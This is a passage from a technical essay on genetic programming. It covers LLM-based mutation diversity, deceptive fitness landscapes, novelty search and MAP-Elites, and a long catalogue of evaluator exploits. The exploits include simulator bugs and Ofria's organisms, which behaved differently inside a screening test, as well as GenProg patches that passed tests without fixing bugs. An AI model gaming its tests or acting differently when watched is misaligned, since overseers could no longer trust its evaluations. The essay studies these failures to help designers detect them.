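The first experiment combined 50 wordings of the instruction with three starting programs, using Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Of the 150 resulting chains, 87% produced fewer than 20 different skeletons, so over 93% of their mutations returned to a structure the chain had already visited. The median chain had about ten. Ordinary subtree mutation, starting from the same programs and limited to a depth of four, produced about 143 skeletons per chain, so the small language was not what limited the model. Most chains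 found little new after 50 to 100 steps, and one alternated between two programs for most of its length.

The wording of the prompt made a great difference. Gurkan and colleagues repeated four of the instructions 30 times each from the medium-sized starting program:

| What the instruction asked for | Different programs | Different skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
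| "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| a "slightly restructured" program | 44 | 16 |
| "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |

The first of these nearly matches subtree mutation. Individual chains can fall well short of the average, though. In the first experiment, a single chain with the same instruction and starting program produced only 162 programs and 86 skeletons. A model asked for a small mutation can reasonably leave the structure alone, which accounts for some of the low skeleton counts. It doesn't account for the repetition of whole programs, since many small changes were available that the chains never made.

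It is also hard to tell from an instruction how it will perform. Starting from the small program, five instructions that asked for slight, minor or small changes each led to four different programs, while the one that asked for "minor but meaningful" changes led to 41.

Differences between models were just as large when Gurkan and colleagues tried the same four instructions on seven model configurations. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs with a single skeleton. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs, a new one at every step, and up to 225 skeletons, more than subtree mutation did. They tested two models with and without reasoning, and both explored more with it. They ran only one chain for each combination of model and instruction, so the exact ranking of the models is uncertain.

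The study covers one small language, and models may behave differently in Python, which is far more common in their training data. It also measured code rather than behaviour. Two agents with the same skeleton can act differently if one avoids walls and the other collects resources, so a chain with few skeletons may still contain useful variety. Having many skeletons also does not guarantee many behaviours.

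Mutation chains without selection also don't show what would happen in a full evolutionary system. Selection could reduce variety further by removing the few unusual programs, or it could push the model away from the forms it keeps returning to. Gurkan and colleagues leave this question open. They suggest that anyone building such a system first run mutation chains without selection, to find a prompt that keeps producing new programs.

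## When better scores lead away from the solution

A population with plenty of variety can still fail if higher scores do not lead towards the solution. This can happen even with a correct fitness function, one that gives the highest score to the right programs and no others. For most of a run, selection compares programs that are all wrong, and the fitness function may rank them in an order that has little to do with how close they are to a solution.

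### Four kinds of difficulty

Researchers often picture the problem as a fitness landscape, an idea from the geneticist Sewall Wright in 1931. Every possible program is a point on the landscape, programs that differ by one change are neighbours, and fitness is height. *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer, 2021) compares the population to hikers who are looking for the highest mountain but can see only the ground near them.

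The search can go wrong in four ways. A local optimum is a program that is fitter than all its neighbours but isn't the best, so a search that accepts only improvements stops there. On a plateau, neighbouring programs have the same fitness, so the search can't use fitness to choose between them. An isolated solution has neighbours that score no better than programs elsewhere, so the search can find it only by luck. In a deceptive landscape, steps that raise fitness tend to lead away from the best solution, which can make the search worse than random guessing.

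Langdon warns that a fitness landscape depends on the operators and on how the system represents solutions. In the MAX problem from the previous section, subtree crossover cannot correct a wrong root, but point mutation can. The landscape is also hard to apply to crossover, because the offspring a program can produce depend on its partner.

### A trap in four bits

The standard example of deception is a trap function. One such function scores strings of four bits, giving 4 points to 1111 and 3 minus the number of ones to any other string. The second-best string is therefore 0000, with 3 points. Strings with three ones score 0, the lowest score, although they are only one bit away from 1111.

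The eight strings that start with 0 average 1.5 points, and the eight that start with 1 average 1.125. If a population contains all 16 strings equally often, fitness-proportional selection raises the share that start with 0 from 50% to 57% in one generation. Fixing more bits does not reveal the mistake until the string is complete:

| Bits fixed at the start | Average score if they are zeros | Average score if they are ones |
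|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |

A hill climber that always makes the best single change reaches 1111 only if it starts there or at a string with three ones, which is 5 of the 16 possible starts. All other starts lead to 0000. If a problem consists of ten such blocks and the score is their sum, the climber solves all ten from about one in 112,000 random starts.

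This score correctly gives its highest value to the string the designer wants. Another rule, which counts the ones, has the same best string but is trivial to optimise. The two rules differ only in how they rank the other 15 strings. This failure differs from that of a wrongly specified score, which gives its highest value to something the designer does not want.

MAX contains a similar trap. Addition scores higher while the branches are still small, so selection removes multiplication early in the run, even near the root, where the best tree needs it. Despite this deception, GP scales better than random search. According to Langdon, one more level of depth roughly quadruples the time GP needs but squares the number of possible trees that a random search has to choose from.

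### The Santa Fe ant

The best-studied deceptive problem in GP is the Santa Fe ant. A simulated ant moves on a 32-by-32 grid whose opposite edges are joined. A winding trail with gaps contains 89 pellets of food. The ant can move forward, turn left or turn right. The function IfFoodAhead runs its first branch if the square ahead contains food and its second branch otherwise, while Prog2 and Prog3 run two or three branches in order. The program repeats until a time limit, and its fitness is the number of pellets eaten.

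The smallest solutions have 11 nodes, and this is one of them:

(Prog3 (IfFoodAhead Move (Prog3 Left Left (IfFoodAhead Move Right))) Move Right)

On a straight stretch, the ant begins each repetition facing to the right of the trail. If it finds no food there, it turns around and checks the other side. If that side has none either, it turns back to the trail, moves one square forward and faces right again. This also carries it across gaps.

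There are 2,554,416 programs of 11 nodes, and Langdon found that 12 of them are solutions, or about one in 213,000. He also compared how many programs different methods have to run for a 99% chance of finding a solution:

| Method | Programs run |
|---|---|
| Random programs of 18 nodes | 400,000 |
| Random programs of 50 nodes | 2,700,000 |
| Random programs of 500 nodes | 4,700,000 |
| Random trees made by Koza's usual method | 15,000,000 |
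| GP with subtree crossover | 450,000 |
| Simulated annealing, two versions | 435,000 and 748,000 |
| Hill climbing, four versions | 186,000 to 1,671,000 |
| Evolutionary programming with a size limit | 136,000 |

GP does slightly worse than random search over programs of 18 nodes. That comparison is somewhat unfair to GP, because nobody facing a new problem knows that 18 is a good size. GP needs about 33 times fewer programs than random search over the kind of trees GP starts from. But the best method in the table beats well-chosen random search by a factor of only about three.

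*Why Ants are Hard* (Langdon and Poli, 1998) describes a rugged landscape of plateaus separated by deep valleys, with many local optima and many solutions. The smallest solutions are isolated. Langdon reports that no neighbour of an 11-node solution scores more than 36, and most score below 24. The program above has 16 neighbours that differ in one node and keep its shape. If the last leaf changes from Right to Left, for example, the ant reverses direction at every step and shuttles between two squares as soon as there is no food beside it.

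They also found deception by studying schemas, patterns that fix some nodes of a program and leave the others open. A schema's fitness is the average over all programs that match it. Neither the fittest schemas nor the fittest tree shapes contain any solutions, and some parts of the solutions have below-average fitness. Program size is misleading too. Random search finds solutions most easily among programs of about 18 nodes, but longer programs are fitter on average. A schema taken from one of the smallest solutions scores above average only if it fixes a large part of that solution.

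This analysis covers changes to single nodes in trees of fixed size and shape, whereas subtree crossover changes both size and shape, so it explains the trouble with hill climbing better than the trouble with GP. A different experiment gives more direct evidence about GP. The joined edges and the time limit let simple-minded programs score well, and Langdon changed the training so that the ant had to follow the trail in roughly the right order. A simple GP system then performed about three times better. The trail was the same, so much of the original difficulty seems to have come from how the score ranked incomplete programs.

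Langdon and Poli (2002) wrote that deception had not received the recognition it deserved in GP. Researchers who work on bit strings had already disagreed about its importance. Whitley concluded in 1991 that the only challenging problems are those that involve some deception, while Grefenstette, and Mitchell and colleagues, argued in 1992 that the field overemphasised it. Part of the disagreement comes from how deception is defined. David Goldberg's original 1987 definition concerns small parts that score well but do not combine into the best solution, as in the trap function.

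### Measuring how misleading a score is

One way to measure deception is to compare a solution's fitness with its distance from the best solution. Jones and Forrest, in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, introduced this measure in 1995:

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f,d)}{\sigma_f\,\sigma_d}$$

Here $f$ is fitness, $d$ is the distance to the best solution, and $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_d$ are their standard deviations. For bit strings, the distance is the number of bits that differ. By the usual rule of thumb, a problem is straightforward if $r$ is below −0.15 and misleading if $r$ is above 0.15. In between, $r$ alone is inconclusive, and one has to look at a plot of fitness against distance.

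For the four-bit trap, the covariance is 0.375, $\sigma_f$ is about 1.10 and $\sigma_d$ is 1, so r is about 0.34. The measure therefore correctly classifies the problem as misleading. If the score counts ones, r is −1. If a string of 20 bits scores only when every bit is right, r is about −0.004, because the solution is isolated. Jones and Forrest report that the measure correctly classifies some problems that are deceptive but easy and others that are difficult but not deceptive.

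The measure's weakness is that it ignores how the search moves. Altenberg (1997), in *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis*, built a counterexample in which fitness falls as the number of switches between 0 and 1 along the string rises, adjusted so that all ones is the single best string. Swapping every 0 and 1 leaves the number of switches unchanged but turns a string close to the best one into one far from it. Fitness and distance are therefore almost uncorrelated, and the plot shows no useful pattern. By the rule of thumb, the problem should be hard.

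A genetic algorithm with crossover nevertheless solves it fairly easily. The strings 11110000 and 00001111 are each four bits away from the best string, but swapping their second halves produces it in one step. With 24-bit strings, all 200 of Altenberg's runs succeeded. With 50-bit strings, 41% succeeded, after testing on average about a million strings, or one billionth of all possible strings. The failed runs had converged prematurely. When he instead measured distance by the number of crossovers needed, the correlation predicted the result correctly.

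Distance is harder to define for program trees, because a problem usually has many solutions of different shapes. In *A Study of Fitness Distance Correlation as a Difficulty Measure*, Tomassini, Vanneschi and colleagues (2005) applied the measure to GP using a distance that compares the structure of trees. It was a good guide to difficulty in nearly all their cases, but they also constructed a landscape on which it gives contradictory indications. Because the calculation requires a known solution, designers can use the measure to explain why a problem is hard, but not to predict the difficulty of a problem that nobody has solved.

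### Searching for new behaviour instead of better scores

If the score points the wrong way, the search might do better without it. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, introduced novelty search, which selects programs for behaving differently from earlier ones and ignores how good they are. It works as follows:

1. Run each program and record a description of its behaviour, such as the place where a robot stopped.
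2. Compare that description with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier programs.
3. Calculate the program's novelty, which is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours.
4. Add the program to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
5. Breed the next generation from the most novel programs, and stop if any program meets the goal.

In symbols, if $\mu_i$ is the i-th nearest behaviour, the novelty of program x is

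$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

Suppose four robots stop at positions 0, 1, 2 and 10 along a corridor, and k is 2. The robot at 10 has a novelty of (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5 and the robot at 1 has only 1, so the search breeds mainly from the one at 10. If many of its descendants stop near 10, that place is no longer novel. The archive prevents the search from cycling through the same behaviours, because it still contains those that have disappeared from the population.

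Novelty search is meant to preserve what Lehman and Stanley call stepping stones, the intermediate behaviours that lead to a solution without scoring well themselves. In their example of a walking robot, a score for distance can favour a robot that falls forward as far as possible, although falling further does not lead to walking. Novelty search rewards new ways of falling only until it has found enough of them.

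In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested this on simulated robots in two mazes. They evolved the neural networks that controlled the robots, not program trees. Under the ordinary fitness function, a robot scored higher the closer it stopped to the goal. Both mazes had dead ends close to the goal, and in the harder maze the robot had to move through places with much lower scores to reach the goal. Novelty search used only the robot's stopping position to describe its behaviour. As a control, some runs selected parents at random. Each run could test up to 250,000 networks.

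| Maze | Novelty search | Fitness | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

(A later passage of the paper gives four successes for fitness-based search on the hard maze.) On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average and fitness-based search about 56,000.

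The hard maze fits the definition of deception well. Only a robot at the goal gets the maximum score, so the fitness function is correct, yet selecting by fitness was no better than selecting at random. The result also shows that novelty search does more than weaken selection, because random selection does that too. Greater variety alone was not enough, since the fitness-based runs already used fitness sharing.

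On a two-legged walking robot, the difference was smaller but still clear. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced controllers that walked 4.0 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 metres for fitness-based search. The best controller from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8 metres for the best from fitness-based search.

There is also some evidence from GP, where novelty search outperformed fitness-based search on the Santa Fe ant and a version of the maze. *Efficiently Evolving Programs Through The Search For Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2010) reports that novelty search also seemed less prone to bloat. The protection theory would predict this, because introns that keep behaviour unchanged lose their advantage if selection no longer rewards a child for behaving exactly like its parent.

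### Where novelty search fails

One objection is that the designer still supplies knowledge of the task, but through the description of behaviour instead of the fitness function. In the maze, the stopping position is what determines success. An enclosed maze has a limited number of places to stop, so a search that keeps reaching new ones will probably reach the goal eventually.

Lehman and Stanley reply that the fitness function used the same information, the robot's final position. On the hard maze, they also varied how the robot's behaviour was described. Recording 200 positions along its route, which gives 400 dimensions, did not noticeably hurt the search. Neither did dividing the maze into a fairly coarse grid and treating all positions in a square as identical. The search did worst with a four-by-four grid, where it needed about 117,000 evaluations on average, three times the usual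 number.

The choice of behaviour description still matters. Only 11 of 40 runs succeeded when the description was the fitness score itself. The score treats all positions at the same distance from the goal as one behaviour, so after a robot has ended up in a dead end, the search can fail to recognise a useful robot on the other side of a wall as new. The experiments therefore show that the description can be crude or very detailed, as long as it distinguishes the stepping stones from behaviours the search has already seen.

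Large spaces of possible behaviour are a more serious problem for novelty search. When two outer walls of the maze were removed, a robot could always do something new by stopping at a different place outside, without learning anything about walls. Novelty search succeeded in only 5% of these runs. Lehman and Stanley point out that fitness-based search did no better, but that doesn't help someone who needs the maze solved. They accept that novelty search is unlikely to suit every problem, and name pattern classification as a case where nothing naturally limits the possible behaviours.

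*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* claims that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score reveals about which way to search. This is plausible but hard to assess. Ambitious tasks often have larger spaces of behaviour too, and novelty search is weakest in large spaces.

Novelty search also does not reward refining a solution once it has found one. Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009 with a system that could reward novelty, fitness or both. Novelty alone found solutions fastest, but the combination found more precise ones.

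### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity search builds on that combination, and tries to find many programs that are each good and behave differently. Its best-known method is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The designer chooses a few features of behaviour and divides their possible values into cells, which together form a map. The search then repeats a short loop:

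1. Pick a filled cell at random and make a changed copy of the program in it.
2. Run the copy to get its fitness and its features.
3. Put the copy in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or contains a less fit program. Otherwise, discard it.

Programs compete on fitness only with others in the same cell. A program with a poor score survives if it is the best found so far in its cell, and it is as likely to have offspring as the highest-scoring program on the map.

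In a 20-bit version of the trap, all ones scores 20, and any other string scores 19 minus its number of ones. Suppose a search starts from all zeros and flips one random bit at a time. A hill climber never leaves the starting string. MAP-Elites, with the number of ones as its feature, has 21 cells. It keeps a string with one 1, then one with two, and so on, even though each scores lower than the last. It reaches the solution after about 1,100 changes on average, while random guessing takes about a million tries.

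This depends entirely on the feature. If the map has only two cells, one for strings that start with 0 and one for strings that start with 1, the best string in each cell, other than the solution, has at most one 1. The search fills the cells with these two strings, discards everything closer to the solution, and never reaches it.

Besides helping a search escape traps, maps can help a robot adapt to damage. In 2015, Antoine Cully, Clune and colleagues used MAP-Elites to find about 13,000 ways for a six-legged robot to walk. When they damaged the robot, it tried promising gaits from the map and in less than two minutes found one that worked.

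The number of cells limits how many features a designer can use. With ten levels per feature, two features give 100 cells, but six give a million. Most of a map that large would stay empty for a long time, and programs in different cells would rarely compete. A designer therefore has to choose a few features, often before knowing which differences in behaviour lead to a solution.

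## High scores for the wrong behaviour: flawed measures and flawed simulators

In the trap function and the hard maze, the right solution had the highest score but was hard to reach. A search can also reach very high scores easily and produce nothing useful, because the score rewards the wrong thing. An evaluator exploit is a program that earns high fitness through a flaw in the score, the tests or the simulator, without doing the intended task.

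*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such cases from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. Many of the accounts involve bodies, neural networks or circuits rather than programs, but they are still relevant to GP because the experiments use the same loop of scoring, selection and variation.

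### Why selection finds exploits

Tournament selection compares programs only by their fitness scores, so a program that exploits a bug beats one that does the task but scores slightly lower. Its children usually inherit the exploit, which then spreads through the population. According to Lehman and colleagues, searches come across exploits so often because exploiting a loophole is often simpler than achieving the desired outcome.

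Karl Sims's simulated creatures, from 1994, illustrate the problem. Their bodies were made of connected blocks, and small neural networks, which evolved together with the bodies, moved the joints. Sims wanted creatures that could move over land, so he scored each one by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The early runs produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further.

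If creatures are scored on their average horizontal speed over ten seconds, a rigid pole of height h scores roughly h/20 by toppling, because its midpoint moves h/2 sideways. A 10-metre pole therefore scores about 0.5 metres per second with no moving parts, and a taller one scores more. Walking needs several joints that push in the right order, and a creature with half of a walking gait may not move at all. To stop creatures from scoring by falling over, Sims let each one settle at the start of the simulation before measuring its speed.

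A search also tends to find whichever kind of high-scoring solution is most common. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved the connections between two light sensors and two wheels on small real robots, which were supposed to drive towards a light. The textbook solution steers towards the light with small corrections, but many of the robots spun their way there in loops. Watson and Ficici found that a very large range of connection strengths produces spinning, while the textbook solution needs a delicate balance. The spinning robots did reach the light, so this was not an exploit. For most of the exploits below, Lehman and colleagues don't compare how common each kind of solution was, so the claim that the exploits were easier to reach rests largely on plausibility.

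### Flaws in the measure

In *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (2008), Krčah also evolved bodies together with their control networks. According to Lehman and colleagues, he bred some of his creatures to jump as high as possible, and first scored them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity. The runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, and occasionally a tall tower that stood still.

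If a creature's weight is spread evenly, a 15 cm jumper raises its centre of gravity to about 14.5 cm. A motionless tower 30 cm tall scores higher because its centre of gravity is at 15 cm.

Krčah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had been lowest at the start, so a tower that stood still would score nothing. The new runs produced very tall creatures whose scores were nearly ten times better, and he discovered that they were not jumping only when he watched them. Each creature had a heavy "head" on a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot up over itself.

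Both scores track the height of a single point on the body, which can be high without the creature jumping. Measuring the gap between the ground and whichever part of the creature is lowest at each moment would be closer to what Krčah wanted, since both the tower and the tumbling pole touch the ground most of the time.

In other cases the measure leaves out a requirement so obvious that nobody thought to state it. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a system of lenses that beat two supposedly optimal families of designs by a factor of two. It met every formal specification, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions, scoring each layout by a standard criterion from geology. The best-scoring layouts were chaotic piles of angular rocks that an expert rejected immediately.

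### Regularities in the tests

A score that measures the right thing can still mislead if the tests contain a pattern. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks to study how a network can learn something new without forgetting what it already knows. Each network met a series of objects and decided whether to eat them, receiving a reward for eating food and a punishment for eating poison. The poisonous objects changed at random every generation, so evolution could not build the answer into the network, and it had to learn during its lifetime.

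Some high-scoring networks in an experiment by Ellefsen and colleagues had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. The objects always alternated between food and poison, so a network could do well by reversing its response after each reward, whatever the object looked like. Ellefsen and colleagues solved the problem by randomising the order. If food and poison are equally common, the same rule is right only half the time when the order is random.

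### Flaws in the simulator

In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, Feldt (1998) evolved programs to control a system that stops aircraft on a runway. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the program decides how hard to brake the drums. The program has to stop aircraft of 4 to 25 tonnes, arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second, without overloading the brakes, the aircraft or the pilot.

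Robert Feldt expected that evolving good programs for braking aircraft would take many generations. Lehman and colleagues recount that almost perfect programs appeared nearly at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he began to suspect the simulator. When the force on the hook became too large for the computer to store, the number rolled over, as a car's mileage counter does after its highest reading. The simulator then sometimes recorded a force of zero, which meant no strain on the aircraft or the pilot, so a program that braked with enormous force got a perfect score.

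More fitness cases would not have helped, because each one would have gone through the same faulty calculation. Feldt's paper makes the general point that the evaluation environment must be free of errors because it scores every program, which makes it "a single point of failure" in the process.

William Punch and a group of physicists had a similar problem when they searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. They hoped to find a new structure like the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. They scored each arrangement with a well-vetted model of the forces between the atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space, which is physically impossible, but the model gave that arrangement a very low energy. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, and the next run found another low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended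 the collaboration.

Simulated motion offers many such openings. Sims's simulator moved its swimming creatures forward in small time steps by Euler's method, which assumes that speed and force stay constant during each step. A weight on a spring shows what can go wrong. Its energy should stay constant, but Euler's method gives

$$E_{\text{next}} = E\,(1 + \omega^2\,\Delta t^2),$$

where $\Delta t$ is the length of a step and $\omega$ is 2π times the number of swings per second. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that swings once per second gains about 4% in energy every second. One that swings ten times per second ends each second with about 51 times the energy it had at the start. Sims's creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the resulting errors pushed them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

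His jumping creatures exploited a different bug. If they knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way, the collision code threw them into the air. The better measure of jumping suggested above would have rewarded this too, since these creatures did leave the simulated ground. After Sims fixed the bugs, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

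Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft-bodied robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. During the long time steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground, and the simulator corrected this with an upward force. The energy this force added made the robots vibrate and drift. The team fixed the problem by raising the minimum robot size, increasing the damping on contact with the ground, and changing the rule that set the length of the time steps.

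Sometimes the flaw is in software that the designer did not write. In a 1997 student competition in five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, an evolved neural network won many games by playing its first move extremely far away. Its opponents' programs enlarged their boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. Researchers at the University of Freiburg evolved networks to play the Atari game Q\*bert, and one raised the record from about 24,000 points to nearly a million. It used a sequence of moves after which the game never advanced to the next level but kept awarding points.

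### Physical surroundings

Testing candidates on real hardware removes the simulator, but the score can then depend on the hardware's surroundings. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved circuits on a chip that software can rewire, using 100 of its 4,096 cells. The task was to output one voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone, without a clock or external timing components. Fitness was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones.

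Under this measure, a circuit that only passed its input to its output scored slightly above zero because of small measurement errors, and the search got stuck on these useless circuits. Adrian Thompson recalibrated the measure so that they scored exactly zero.

After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit separated the tones perfectly. To find out which cells it used, he fixed them at constant values one after another and checked the output. Only 32 cells mattered, and a few of those had no wired path to the output. These few presumably influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

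The circuit does the intended task, so it is not an exploit, but it was scored on only one patch of one chip, at temperatures within about five degrees of 31 °C. It worked perfectly over that range, but not at 23.5 °C or 43 °C. On another part of the same chip its score fell by about 7%, although another circuit from the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there. Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit exploited manufacturing peculiarities of the particular chip. That may well be true, but Thompson did not try a second chip in this study. As a remedy, he proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures, though he said success was not certain.

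The best-known case of this kind dates from 2002, when Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, described attempts to evolve an oscillator from ten transistors. The circuit was supposed to produce a steady signal at 25 kHz. Paul Layzell first rewarded only genuine oscillation, but random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so the search had nothing to select. He therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise:

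$$\text{fitness} = a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr)$$

Here $a$ is the average strength of the signal and $f$ is its average frequency. $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings, so their ratio rewards a constant frequency. The constant $k$ converts frequency into volts, with 25 kHz equal to 3 volts. A steady signal at the 25 kHz target therefore adds 3 to the score, and one at 20 kHz adds 2.4. Below 60 Hz only $a$ counts, because a circuit might have picked up the 50 Hz hum of mains electricity.

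Ten of the 20 runs produced true oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but on an oscilloscope their signals were weak and changed frequency rapidly. They seem to have been amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, using the tracks of the circuit board as an aerial. The designers had excluded another outside source of a signal but missed this one. The readings covered only two thousandths of a second, and the radio signals were stable enough over that time for the circuits to score well.

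Even some of the true oscillators depended on their surroundings and stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, apparently because of tiny disturbances in the power supply. A longer measurement would probably have exposed the radios, but Bird and Layzell were less interested in fixing the test than in the fact that the search had produced a sensor nobody had specified. They argue that tighter constraints would make circuits easier to understand but would rule out such discoveries.

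### Passing a screening test

Charles Ofria's digital organisms were short programs that copied themselves and evolved without a fitness function. They ran faster, and so copied themselves faster, if they performed certain computing tasks. To study how the organisms adapt to a high mutation rate, Ofria had to prevent them from simply becoming faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

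Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They passed the test because they appeared not to reproduce, but outside it they reproduced faster than their parents.

Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates continued to rise because organisms evolved that performed the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test without performing it, and it still copied itself faster whenever it performed the task in the normal environment.

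The repair that worked was to monitor the organisms during the run instead of in a separate test. The system tracked copying rates along each line of descent and removed any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

### What the repairs show

A single patch was enough when it removed what the exploit depended on. A random order contains no alternation to follow, and a creature that has already fallen over has no height left to turn into speed. Other patches failed because they blocked one way of getting the score but left the underlying flaw in place. Forbidding atoms to share a point did not make the energy model reliable for other impossible arrangements, and an organism could still pass Ofria's test by luck after he made the inputs random. His final version measured copying in the environment where copying counted, so organisms no longer gained anything by behaving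 differently during a test.

This is much easier to see afterwards. Krčah's second score must have looked like a proper repair too, because it excluded the towers. Saying that a repair "worked" means only that nobody reported another exploit after it, which doesn't show that none exists.

Researchers cannot identify an exploit from the score alone, although a perfect score that arrives suspiciously early can be a hint, as it was for Feldt. The other researchers had to look at other evidence, such as a video of the creature, the wiring of the network or the trace on an oscilloscope. Lehman and colleagues therefore advise designers to watch their evolved solutions regularly and to look for exploits in a set-up beforehand, as an adversary would.

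### What exploits are good for

An exploit also reveals a bug, and the one Feldt's programs found would have undermined any other use of the simulator. In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, Feldt (1999) later proposed using evolution for a similar purpose, by evolving programs early in a project to find out which inputs are difficult and what trade-offs different requirements would involve. Lehman and colleagues count his work among the early studies that led to search-based software engineering, which applies search algorithms to problems such as testing.

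David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to control a simulated robot arm when the networks suddenly began taking five times as long to evolve. A change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. The networks still reached their targets by turning the elbow slowly away and whipping it back, which swung the whole robot round. This behaviour exposed the bug and was also a usable way to operate a damaged arm.

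Some results that look like exploits turn out to be correct. Babak Hodjat's GP system solved a multiplexer problem with fewer rules than seemed possible. The team assumed the fitness calculation was wrong, but the solution passed when they tested it on every possible input. The program used the order in which the system evaluated its rules as part of its logic.

### Anecdotes without a rate

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists and selected 32 from 90 submissions, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers. The stories come from the people who ran the experiments and cover many kinds of system over more than two decades. They are good evidence that exploits occur widely, but they can't show how often, because nobody counted the experiments that went as planned. Many of the 32 describe legitimate solutions or parallels with biology rather than exploits.

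The selection of examples probably favours memorable failures over dull ones. Failures are also underreported, since papers usually describe the final experiment and leave out earlier ones that went wrong. Lehman and colleagues write that a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they selected is "likely the most common way" evolution surprises them, but that is a judgement from experience. Even Bird and Layzell, who give the number of runs, do not say how many of the ten that failed to produce an oscillator produced a radio.

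There is less evidence about evolved programs. Of the exploits described here, only Feldt's and Ofria's involved them, and Ofria's did not involve a designed score. The collection's other GP examples are from automated program repair, where a system called GenProg evolved patches that passed a test suite without fixing the bug.

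## Passing the tests without doing the task

A specification defines what a program should do on every input, but a test suite checks only some inputs, and often only some properties of the output. When fitness is the number of tests passed, the test suite is a proxy for the specification. A program overfits when it passes the tests but fails on other inputs.

### How wrong programs get through

Suppose every test has a yes-or-no answer and a program is right on a random half of all inputs. It passes 20 independent tests with probability $(1/2)^{20}$, or about one in a million. That sounds safe, but GP tries many programs. If a million such programs each have a separate chance, the probability that at least one passes is

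$$1-\left(1-2^{-20}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.61.$$

With 40 tests, this probability falls to about one in a million, so luck alone can't explain false solutions to a large test suite. But GP doesn't need to pass all the tests at once, because selection rewards partial passes. Suppose a program passes 10 of 20 tests, each mutation reverses its answer to one random test, and selection keeps only improvements. The expected number of mutations before it passes all 20 is

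$$20\left(\tfrac{1}{10}+\tfrac{1}{9}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{1}\right) \approx 59.$$

The program may still be right on only half of all other inputs. Real mutations are rarely this precise, but a program that gains one special case after another improves in much the same way.

The fewer inputs a program gets wrong, the more likely it is to pass every test. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs has about a 13% chance of passing 200 random tests. If the inputs it gets wrong all share a feature that no test input has, it always passes.

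### GenProg

GenProg applies GP to bugs in existing C programs. It evolves patches, which are lists of changes to the faulty program. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, describe the algorithm, which needs a test suite with at least one failing test:

1. Find the statements that run during the failing tests.
2. Create a population of random patches that delete code at those places or put in code copied from elsewhere in the same program.
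3. Apply each patch, run the tests, and compute a weighted count of the tests passed.
4. Select patches by this score, then recombine and mutate them.
5. Repeat until a patch passes every test or time runs out, and strip a successful patch of unnecessary changes.

Copying code from the same program keeps the search to a manageable size. The idea is that programs are repetitive, so a program that gets some logic wrong in one place probably gets it right in another.

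Lehman and colleagues describe three cases in which GenProg exploited weaknesses in its tests. In one, MIT Lincoln Labs tested it on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked only whether the output was in order. The evolved patch made the program return an empty list, which passed because it had no items out of order. The patch would have failed a test that also compared the output's items with the input's.

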